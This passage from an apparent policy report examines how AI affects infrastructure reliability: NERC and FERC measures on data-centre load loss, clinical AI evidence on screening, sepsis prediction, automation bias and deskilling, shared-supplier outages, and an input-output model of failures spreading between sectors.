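2. Work out how much of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make a dangerous amount of it disconnect.
3. Study a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test sites when they connect, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
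5. Fix weaknesses on the grid's side so that ordinary faults do not cut off these customers, and work with the customers on staying connected.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

The fifth action sets a firm target only for load that the grid cuts off. It expressly excludes reductions that customers initiate, such as the one in July 2024. For those, NERC asks companies to seek improvements from customers "where possible". NERC had little choice, because data centre companies were not on its register and it could not give them orders.

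The alert also carried no penalties. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the seven actions, but the alert itself says it creates no such obligation. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert and answer its questions by 3 August, 12 days after the second Virginia event.

Companies report how much work each action would take, whether they already do it and, if not, whether they plan to start in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. NERC then gives federal regulators an anonymised summary. This is a reasonable way to find out where companies are falling behind, but the answers measure preparedness only indirectly. A company can truthfully report that it collects protection settings when half its customers have sent in old ones, and companies are not asked how many megawatts would disconnect after a fault.

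### A rule with most of the limits still to come

Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to file one or more mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026).

NERC first had to bring data centres under its authority. In August, NERC (2026) proposed two new categories of registered company, the computational load owner and the computational load operator. It also drafted three standards. Meier (2026) summarised them for companies in Texas in *NERC Computational Load Update*: one covers studies and data, another covers communication and following operators' instructions, and the third covers recorders and coordinating protection settings.

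Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, had estimated approval in the first quarter of 2027.

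None of these measures will require a data centre to stay connected during an ordinary fault, an ability engineers call "ride-through". Wharton told PJM's members that the first standards would set no minimum for it, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. Its drafting team chose to start with processes and data, partly because the technical details were still changing and partly to meet the deadline. This sequence makes some sense because a limit is hard to enforce without recorders, but it means that in the first year the authorities will mostly learn how bad the problem is.

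PJM has already proposed its own rules to keep data centres and other large computational loads connected during disturbances, and asked FERC to approve them on 16 November (PJM, 2026).

NERC's registration threshold may leave a gap. In the spring, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV or above. By August it had raised the threshold to 50 MW and 100 kV. The change spares smaller sites a lot of paperwork, but the danger comes from the total load that disconnects at once. Eighty sites of 45 MW each would add up to 3,600 MW, nearly as much as the July 2026 loss, and none would have to register. Whether this matters depends on how many such sites there are and how closely they cluster, which grid companies could check in their customer records.

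### What the new measurements would reveal

The table combines the data requested from grid companies in the May alert with the recordings that the draft standards would require. The last column uses the labels that apply to indicators in any sector.

| Quantity | What it would reveal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest demand by season, and planned growth | How much load a fault could reach | Proxy, leading |
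| Share of power used by computers, as opposed to cooling and other equipment | How the site will react, since cooling motors and computers respond differently to a dip | Proxy, leading |
| Voltages and times at which the site disconnects, including settings of its backup power | How much load a particular fault would remove | Direct, leading |
| Conditions for reconnecting, and the fastest rise and fall in demand | Whether generators could keep up when the load returns | Direct, leading |
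| On-site generation | When the site would leave the grid, and whether its generators run alongside it | Proxy, leading |
| Use of the site: AI training, running AI models, ordinary computing or cryptocurrency | What pattern of demand to expect | Proxy, leading |
| Time-stamped record of circuit breakers opening | Which device acted first | Direct, lagging |
| Recordings of voltage and current where the site meets the grid | Whether the site did what its settings predicted | Direct, lagging |

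The disconnection settings are probably the most valuable. In a hypothetical cluster of data centres using 1,000 MW, sites using 600 MW disconnect after three voltage dips within a minute, sites using 250 MW switch to batteries and always reconnect immediately, and sites using 150 MW switch to flywheels and need someone to reconnect them. One dip would remove 150 MW for a sustained period, and three within a minute would remove 750 MW. Demand before the dips is the same in both cases, so a utility that recorded only demand could not tell a mild fault from a serious one.

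With settings from every site, planners could calculate the largest loss that any single fault would cause. The alert's second action is for planners to do roughly this and pass the amounts to the people who balance supply and demand. The largest loss would be a direct, leading indicator that operators could compare with the loss their grid can withstand. The calculation would also have to include the second wave of sites, which disconnect because the first group's disconnection has raised the voltage.

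Its weak point is that the settings on file may not match the equipment. The draft standards would require owners to show that the two match and to update their data at least every 13 months, or sooner after certain changes. This check would still only compare one document with another. Meier lists checking models against what a site did in a real disturbance, and mandatory reporting of unexpected disconnections, among the standards still to be drafted.

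Faults on power lines are common, and each one is a small test of how nearby data centres respond. If recorders show that a fault disconnected 40 MW of data-centre load when the model predicted none, engineers can correct the model before a larger fault occurs. Financial regulators have very few comparable chances to test whether AI models will all sell at once.

### How much of this is due to AI?

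NERC found that the 1,500 MW of load lost in the July 2024 event came entirely from data centres, but its review does not break down what they were computing, so the whole loss cannot be attributed to AI. The power supplies involved would have behaved the same way if the servers had been streaming video. AI contributes by adding data centres, which increases the amount of load that can disconnect at once.

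Cryptocurrency mines cause a similar problem with different equipment. NERC (2026) reviewed separately in January how they react when faults briefly lower the voltage. PJM (2026) drew several lessons from that review, including that cooling equipment needs better coordination with the rest of a site and that engineers should track how widely recovery times vary. PJM also warned that improvements were unlikely to help when a fault affects several of a line's conductors at once.

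Some large losses of load have nothing to do with computing. ERCOT's list of large loads that dropped off after faults since 2023 includes three events that were each caused by a single industrial customer's electronically controlled motors. An indicator that attributed every lost megawatt to data centres would have wrongly included them.

One hazard is largely specific to AI training. Thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so a site's power demand can rise and fall every few seconds. If demand at a 500 MW site swung by 40%, the grid would have to absorb repeated swings of 200 MW. Regular swings are worse than random ones because they can reinforce the natural oscillations of generators and lines. NERC's action plan cites both "significant oscillations" and the sudden disconnections as reasons for the May alert, but does not attribute the oscillations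 to AI training alone.

This is why the alert includes a question about what each site is used for, and treats a conversion from cryptocurrency mining to AI training as a reason to study the site again. The two uses might draw the same power from the same connection but behave quite differently. Demand at a site that runs finished models for customers is different again, because it depends on when people use the models.

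Grid companies normally take power stations and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, when customers use less heating and cooling. Data centres use nearly the same amount of power all year. Christopher Pilong of PJM told a FERC conference in October that this steady demand makes those seasons harder to manage (PJM, 2026). Data centres in general cause this problem, and AI's share of it depends on how much of their computing is AI, which the site-use data could eventually show.

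### AI in forecasting and control rooms

Under President Biden's executive order, the Department of Energy published an assessment of AI's benefits and risks for energy infrastructure in April 2024. It described four kinds of risk: AI that fails unintentionally, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. None of these covers data centres as electricity customers. The assessment was published before capable AI agents were common.

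Forecasting is the most established use of AI in power grids. Utilities have used neural networks, an older form of AI, to predict demand since the 1990s, and now also use machine learning to predict wind and solar output. A bad forecast can leave a grid as far out of balance as a mass disconnection. PJM's customers were using about 100,000 MW just before the July 2026 event, so a forecast 4% too low would have left the region 4,000 MW short. But forecasting errors usually emerge over hours, so operators have time to start more power stations or buy power from neighbouring grids.

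Average accuracy is a poor indicator of this risk. Suppose an AI demand forecast is off by 1% on 360 ordinary days and by 8% on five days of extreme heat. Its average error for the year is about 1.1%, which would beat an older method that is off by 1.5% every day. But the grid is most likely to run short of power on those five days, when the AI's error is much larger than the older method's. A regulator would learn more from the size and direction of errors on the days of highest demand. Direction matters because a forecast that is too high costs money, while one that is too low may cause blackouts.

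General-purpose AI currently has little role in the fastest grid controls. In July 2026, the protection devices on Dominion's line cleared each fault in two to three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Engineers set such devices in advance with fixed rules, and a language model that takes seconds to answer could not replace them. But it could help an engineer choose the settings, and a mistake there might go unnoticed until the next fault.

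The more plausible role for AI is giving advice over minutes or hours, like the hypothetical control-room assistant in the CSIRO study. Planning offices are further along in adopting AI and face less time pressure. In April 2025, for example, PJM announced that it would work with Google on AI tools for handling power stations' requests to connect to the grid. CSET found no generative AI in operational technology in 2024, but it is unclear how much control rooms use now.

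Utilities could easily begin to measure their reliance on AI. They could report whether an AI system may only display information, recommend an action, or carry one out. They could then record how often staff accept its recommendations and how many of those an engineer later judges wrong. The second figure is needed to interpret the first, because a 99% acceptance rate might mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A drill without the AI system would show whether staff can still do the job and would also test the grid's dependence on its AI supplier.

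The May 2026 alert contained 33 questions for the companies that plan and operate the grid. It would have been a convenient place to start asking whether those companies use AI themselves, but none of the questions covered this.

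## How do health authorities analyse and measure AI risk?

Health regulators mostly assess AI one product at a time. A manufacturer states what its software is for, such as marking suspicious areas on a breast scan, and the regulator decides whether the benefit to patients outweighs the danger. This approach has produced evidence about individual AI tools, including a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, that is better than the equivalent evidence in finance or electricity. But it reveals little about what would happen to a country's hospitals if a tool many of them share stopped working.

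### Starting from the patient and the device

This approach suits medicine because a faulty device harms particular patients, whom researchers can count and compare with similar patients treated without it. The regulator can also easily identify the manufacturer and order it to fix the fault.

A product review generally covers how well a device works when staff use it as intended. It doesn't cover how the same staff would manage without the device after relying on it for two years, and it doesn't cover devices in combination. A hospital could buy 20 AI tools, each safe on its own, without anyone checking whether the emergency department could cope if all 20 stopped because they ran on the same cloud service.

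Much hospital software also falls outside the rules for medical devices. Regulators usually don't apply these rules to programs that schedule operations, send bills or order supplies, because the programs don't diagnose or treat anyone. American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the reasons for its advice themselves. A service that summarises patients' charts might or might not qualify for this exemption.

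### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

The Swedish breast-screening trial shows how much the device-by-device approach can establish. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

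Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Doctors diagnosed the rest, called interval cancers, between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a clear result, so AI did not increase false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026). This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that screening with AI support was no worse.

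At these rates, about 82 of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the similarly sized group without AI. Interval cancers were 19.5% of all cancers in the AI group, so screening found about 340. The same calculation gives about 260 for the other group. Screening with AI support therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had one diagnosed later. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing so slowly that finding them early made no difference, a familiar problem in breast screening. However, ecancer reported that women in the AI group were less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in the next two years.

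### Models that lose accuracy

A model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the patients have changed or doctors have started treating them differently. Researchers call this drift. Hospitals have wide experience with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which every hour of delay matters. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

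In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%.

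That gap came from differences in how the model was tested, not from drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each case's onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by detecting sepsis that doctors already knew about. The Michigan team ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

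In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old version.

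The researchers' 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60% of the other 70%, that is only 42% of all cases there.

There is little evidence of drift. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tracked the second version weekly at nine hospitals for five and a half months and detected none. That is a short time, though, and comparisons between hospitals suggest how performance could change over a longer period. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more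 people with several illnesses. If a hospital opened a large cancer ward, the model's performance there might decline with no change to the software.

Drift is also easy to confuse with a change in how common the disease is. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients, which is close to the second version's record at Oregon Health & Science University. If a proportion *p* of patients develop sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is:

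(0.60 × *p*) ÷ (0.60 × *p* + 0.12 × (1 − *p*))

When 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, about 25% of the patients the model flags have it. When only 1.8% develop sepsis, that share falls to 8%. Staff would have nearly four times as many false alarms for each real case, even though the model was as good as before. A regulator who monitored only the share of correct alerts would wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

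Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta's team applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits and got areas under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. If a hospital switched definitions between two audits, the change could mask a real decline in performance or make it look as if performance had declined when it hadn't.

Alerts can also distort the measurement. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers later use those orders to help identify sepsis. The alert could then be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but sepsis rates at their four sites didn't change when the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

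### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead doctors to repeat an AI model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists. They rated breast scans shown with ratings from a supposed AI system, which were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

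Automation bias makes drift more dangerous. Those figures imply that if drift raised the AI's error rate from 5% to 20% of scans, the least experienced group's accuracy would fall from about 77% to 68%, and the most experienced group's from about 80% to 75%. These are laboratory results with planted errors, so they don't show how often wrong advice misleads radiologists at work. The Swedish trial is better evidence for that, because its results include any harm from trusting the AI too much, but they apply only while the AI is about as accurate as it was during the trial.

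Staff can also trust AI too little. The second sepsis model gave hospitals 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. A nurse who has dismissed 30 false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

### Skills that fade with use

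Colonoscopy has an unusually clear measure of a doctor's skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Doctors look for adenomas with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval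 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The team suspects that doctors who get used to prompts become less attentive without them. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked growths.

#### Objections to the Polish study

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload alone could have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubted that doctors with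 an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thought other differences probably remained.

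The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if those centres' earlier results had been partly luck. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination, almost the same as before. If they were missing growths, they were probably missing mainly the less dangerous ones.

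Budzyń's team acknowledged many of these limits and later called the study "hypothesis-generating". The hypothesis could change how researchers interpret other trials. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was more than the 22.4% they found without it but less than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Trials that compare doctors with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefit if AI has already made the unassisted doctors worse. Zhou replied that nobody can tell without checking whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

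#### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

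| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian data fit poorly with a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but they don't rule out a smaller one. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, which may mean they never relied on it much.

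Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of attention might have disappeared once the software was gone.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms throughout. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* noted that the study team included developers of the software.

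The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy, but it is reason enough for hospitals to keep checking. To notice a decline like the one in Poland, a hospital would need to combine many doctors' results. If one doctor finds adenomas in 25 of 100 unassisted examinations, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is wider than the Polish decline.

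### Many hospitals losing one supplier

No widely used clinical AI service has yet failed in a way that shows how losing one would affect a whole health system. The closest large example, which did not involve AI, is the ransomware attack that disabled much of Change Healthcare's service on 21 February 2024. Change Healthcare passes bills, insurance checks and pharmacy transactions between American health-care providers and insurers. The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, says the company handles 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records.

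AHA (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March, nearly three weeks into the outage. Financial harm was reported by 94% and a direct effect on patient care by 74%. More than 80% said the outage affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. That is roughly 480 hospitals with a combined effect of at least $480 million a day, although much of this money was probably delayed rather than lost.

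Hospitals in serious trouble may have been more likely to answer the survey, and their trade group had an interest in showing the government how bad the damage was. The reported effects on care also included delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment, which are very different from the effects of a failure in an operating theatre.

The most useful finding for AI is that hospitals struggled to find alternatives. *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that 67% found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another company. Most had found workarounds, but 81% said these were only somewhat successful. According to AHA, the harm varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its backup suppliers and how much it had relied on Change.

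Hospitals now share AI suppliers on a similar scale. In August 2025, 731 hospitals, or roughly one in eight in the United States, were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Losing it for a day would probably do limited harm, since doctors can recognise sepsis without it. Losing Epic's records software would be far worse, and 56% of American hospitals and health systems used the company's software in 2021. Local retraining gives some protection against a shared mistake, because each hospital system's model is slightly different, but it doesn't protect against a shared outage.

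Breast screening could be more exposed because AI there replaces some of the staff's work. In earlier results from the Swedish trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. If a clinic reduced its staff to match and then lost the software, the remaining radiologists would have about 1.8 times their usual work (1 ÷ 0.56). The clinic could postpone appointments for a day or two without much harm, but after several months of delays, some women would have their cancers found late.

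### What regulators measure now

Device regulators rely heavily on incident reports. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The EU gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. In June 2025, Britain tightened its rules for monitoring devices after sale. Patients and staff there can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

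These reports are lagging indicators, and they depend on someone suspecting the device. Staff notice when an infusion pump stops, but when a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, the doctor sees only a patient getting worse and may never suspect the software. The Michigan researchers found the 1,709 missed cases by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. The number of reports also doesn't show how often a device fails, because regulators often don't know how many times staff have used it.

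European manufacturers must also tell regulators about a significant rise in less serious incidents. These reports can give earlier warning, but they still depend on someone noticing the incidents and linking them to the device.

The FDA has started to look for better measures, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. It also lets manufacturers get approval in advance for specified updates, so they can retrain a model without applying again each time. In Britain, the MHRA's AI Airlock programme lets companies and regulators work together on the problems of testing AI devices.

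The EU's AI Act comes closest to a system-wide view. It will require makers of high-risk AI to monitor their products after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those products interact with other AI systems. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Even when they do, each manufacturer will monitor its own product, and nobody will have to count how many hospitals depend on it.

### Proposed indicators for a whole health system

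The indicators in this table are proposals. None of the reporting rules described above requires them.

| Proposed indicator | How to collect it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emergency patients whose hospitals depend on the same AI model, records system or cloud provider | Hospitals list their suppliers, including those behind the software they buy | Proxy, leading |
| Hours a department can work safely without an AI service | Timed drills | Direct, leading |
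| Extra staff hours needed without the service, compared with the hours available | Staffing records and drills | Direct, leading |
| Accuracy of staff working without AI | Regular audits of unassisted work | Direct, leading |
| Share of wrong AI recommendations that staff accept | Simulated cases with planted errors | Direct, leading |
| Share of hospitals still using a replaced version of a model | Suppliers' customer records | Proxy, leading |
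| Time needed to move to another supplier | Trial moves | Direct, leading |

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response to the Polish study, have already recommended that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. They also want staff to practise regularly with the AI turned off. In their view, it can be reasonable for doctors to spend less effort on a task that AI does well, as long as the hospital preserves enough skill to manage when the AI fails or misleads them.

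The sepsis model shows why it is worth tracking which version is in use. Epic released the better version in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 using its replacement. A regulator who knew only that the new version had tested well could easily overestimate how well patients were protected.

The first two indicators are most useful together. In a hypothetical region, ten hospitals each treat 200 emergency patients a day and could each take 20 more. Six use the same AI service, which fails for 24 hours. Their staff work normally for eight hours, then slow to 70% of their usual pace. Over the remaining 16 hours, each of the six treats 40 fewer patients than usual, a shortfall of 240. The other four hospitals have room for only about 53 of these patients, so about 187 wait. If only one hospital had used the service,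 the other nine could have taken all 40 of its patients. If all six had been able to work normally for 24 hours, nobody would have waited, however many hospitals shared the supplier.

Hospitals already shut down their records systems for planned maintenance, often at night. They could use those hours to measure how long each department can work safely without its AI tools. A quiet night would make most departments look better prepared than they are, so hospitals would also need some drills at busier times, perhaps in a simulation.

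## How does an AI failure in one sector reach the others?

An AI failure can disrupt a hospital that uses no AI. If a cloud company's AI service goes down, a power company that plans its output with that service may have to cut off some customers. A hospital among them would then have to run on generators, even if it has never dealt with the cloud company. Sectors that do not depend on each other can also fail together if they all buy from the same AI supplier. A chart of which sectors depend on which would help analysts foresee the hospital's power cut, but it would show the shared supplier only if someone had added it.

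### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four kinds, which researchers still use. The last column of the table adds hypothetical examples involving AI.

| Kind | What links the infrastructures | Example from 2001 | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
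| Physical | One needs a material or commodity that the other supplies | A railway and a coal-fired power station each supply something the other needs | A data centre needs electricity and cooling water |
| Cyber | One needs information from the other | Computerised systems direct the flow of railcars | A power company schedules its plants using a cloud-based AI forecast |
| Geographic | One local event could damage both | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge | A data centre and a waterworks stand on the same flood plain |
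| Logical | Any other mechanism, often people's decisions | Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion | Hospitals switch off an AI product after a similar one fails at a bank |

Two infrastructures can have several of these links at once. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) calls a one-way link a "dependency" and a two-way link an "interdependency." Through a two-way link, a failure can return to the sector where it began and worsen the damage there.

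Penn State World Campus uses these four kinds as the basis for a course on health-care systems. In the course material, it argues that studying each of a hospital's supporting systems separately is not enough, because the links between them also create weaknesses.

Logical links are the hardest to measure. An engineer can calculate how much cooling water a data centre needs, but not how many hospitals would switch off a product because of bad news from a bank. In *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024) write that researchers have done little work on quantifying these links.

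The physical category covers what a sector needs from its supplier. It is also a poor fit for one AI-related problem, in which a customer disturbs its supplier by suddenly taking less, as Virginia's data centres did to the grid in July 2026.

### When sectors share an AI supplier

Of the 2001 examples, the bridge that carries traffic, a power line and a cable is the most like a shared AI supplier. The three services do not affect one another, but damage to the bridge could cut them all. Similarly, a bank and a hospital a thousand miles apart can each have a cyber dependency on the same AI supplier without depending on each other. An analyst who checked only for links between banks and hospitals would find none, and would miss that a failure at the supplier could make both fail at the same time.

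A shared model can also cause simultaneous failures without an outage. If the bank and the hospital each run their own copy of the same open-weight model, a flaw in that model could lead both to make similar mistakes in the same week. None of the four kinds describes this well, because nothing passes between the two organisations or from the developer to either of them when the failure happens.

The remedies differ too. A generator protects the hospital if the power company fails, but not if the hospital's own AI service does. A second AI supplier would help in that case, provided it didn't use the same model or cloud company as the first. The CSIRO team found little research to guide such choices.

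### Calculating how far a failure spreads

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel prize for a model that predicts how a change in one part of an economy affects the rest. If people buy more cars, for example, carmakers need more steel and steelmakers need more coal. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to infrastructure failures, and Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, developed the theory and method further. The model's basic equation is:

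*q* = *Aq* + *c*

- *q* is a list of each sector's inoperability, the share of its planned service that it fails to deliver. It runs from 0 (normal service) to 1 (no service).
- *A* is a table of how strongly sectors depend on one another. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inoperability that sector *i* would suffer if sector *j* failed completely.
- *c* is a list of the losses that the original event causes directly in each sector.

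Each sector's total loss is therefore the loss that reaches it from other sectors (*Aq*) plus its direct loss (*c*). Since *q* appears on both sides, the equation has to be rearranged:

*q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which acts like the number 1 in multiplication. The superscript −1 means the inverse, and multiplying by a table's inverse is like dividing by a number.

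The following example has four sectors: power (P), AI and cloud services (C), finance (F) and health (H). All the numbers are invented.

| Sector | Dependence on power | Dependence on AI and cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Power (P) | 0 | 0.1 |
| AI and cloud (C) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finance (F) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Health (H) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 0.4 means finance would lose 40% of its service if all AI and cloud services stopped. To keep the example small, we assume that no sector depends on finance or health.

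Suppose a fault removes 20% of AI and cloud services. Power and AI depend on each other, so their losses have to be solved together:

C = 0.2 + 0.5 × P

P = 0.1 × C

Substituting the second line into the first gives C = 0.2 + 0.05 × C, so C is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or 21.1%, and P is 2.1%. The other two follow:

F = 0.2 × 0.021 + 0.4 × 0.211 = 8.8%

H = 0.3 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.211 = 4.8%

Adding up the losses in rounds gives the same result. The original 20% loss reduces power by 2 percentage points, finance by 8 and health by 4. The power shortage then reduces AI and cloud services by a further 1 point, finance by 0.4 and health by 0.6. Each later round is smaller, and the total soon settles.

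Now suppose power companies' dependence on AI rises from 0.1 to 0.4, nothing else changes, and the same fault occurs.

| Sector | Loss when power's dependence on AI is 0.1 | Loss when it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud | 21.1% | 25% |
| Power | 2.1% | 10% |
| Finance | 8.8% | 12% |
| Health | 4.8% | 8% |

Finance loses more, although nothing in finance changed. Half of its additional loss comes from the larger power shortage, and the other half comes from AI and cloud services, which also have less power. A financial regulator that surveyed only banks would have no warning. In health, three-quarters of the additional loss comes through power, so better generators could prevent most of the increase. A second AI supplier could still prevent more of health's total loss, because 5 of the 8 percentage points lost come directly from AI and cloud services.

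The loop between power and AI multiplies the original fault by 1 ÷ (1 − *ab*), where *a* is power's dependence on AI and *b* is AI's dependence on power. The multiplier is 1.05 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. A small increase in either dependence raises the multiplier more when both are already high.

A flaw in a model that several sectors run on their own computers enters the equation through *c* instead of *A*. If the flaw directly removed 5% of service from power, finance and health, the original table would give total losses of 5.3% in power and 7.1% in both finance and health. But the analyst has to know in advance that all three sectors use the model, because the equation cannot be used to find this out.

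### What the equation leaves out

The equation is linear, so doubling the fault doubles every loss. If power and AI each depended on the other by 0.9, the multiplier would be about 5.3, and the 20% fault would become a loss of 105%, which is impossible. Haimes and Jiang presented the linear version as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

Real losses aren't linear, partly because of backup supplies. A data centre with batteries and generators might run normally during a mild power shortage, then shut down completely when its fuel runs out. The equation instead subtracts the same fraction of service for every missing megawatt.

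It also does not represent time, so a 20% loss of AI services produces the same result whether it lasts ten minutes or ten days, though a ten-minute outage would barely affect many hospitals.

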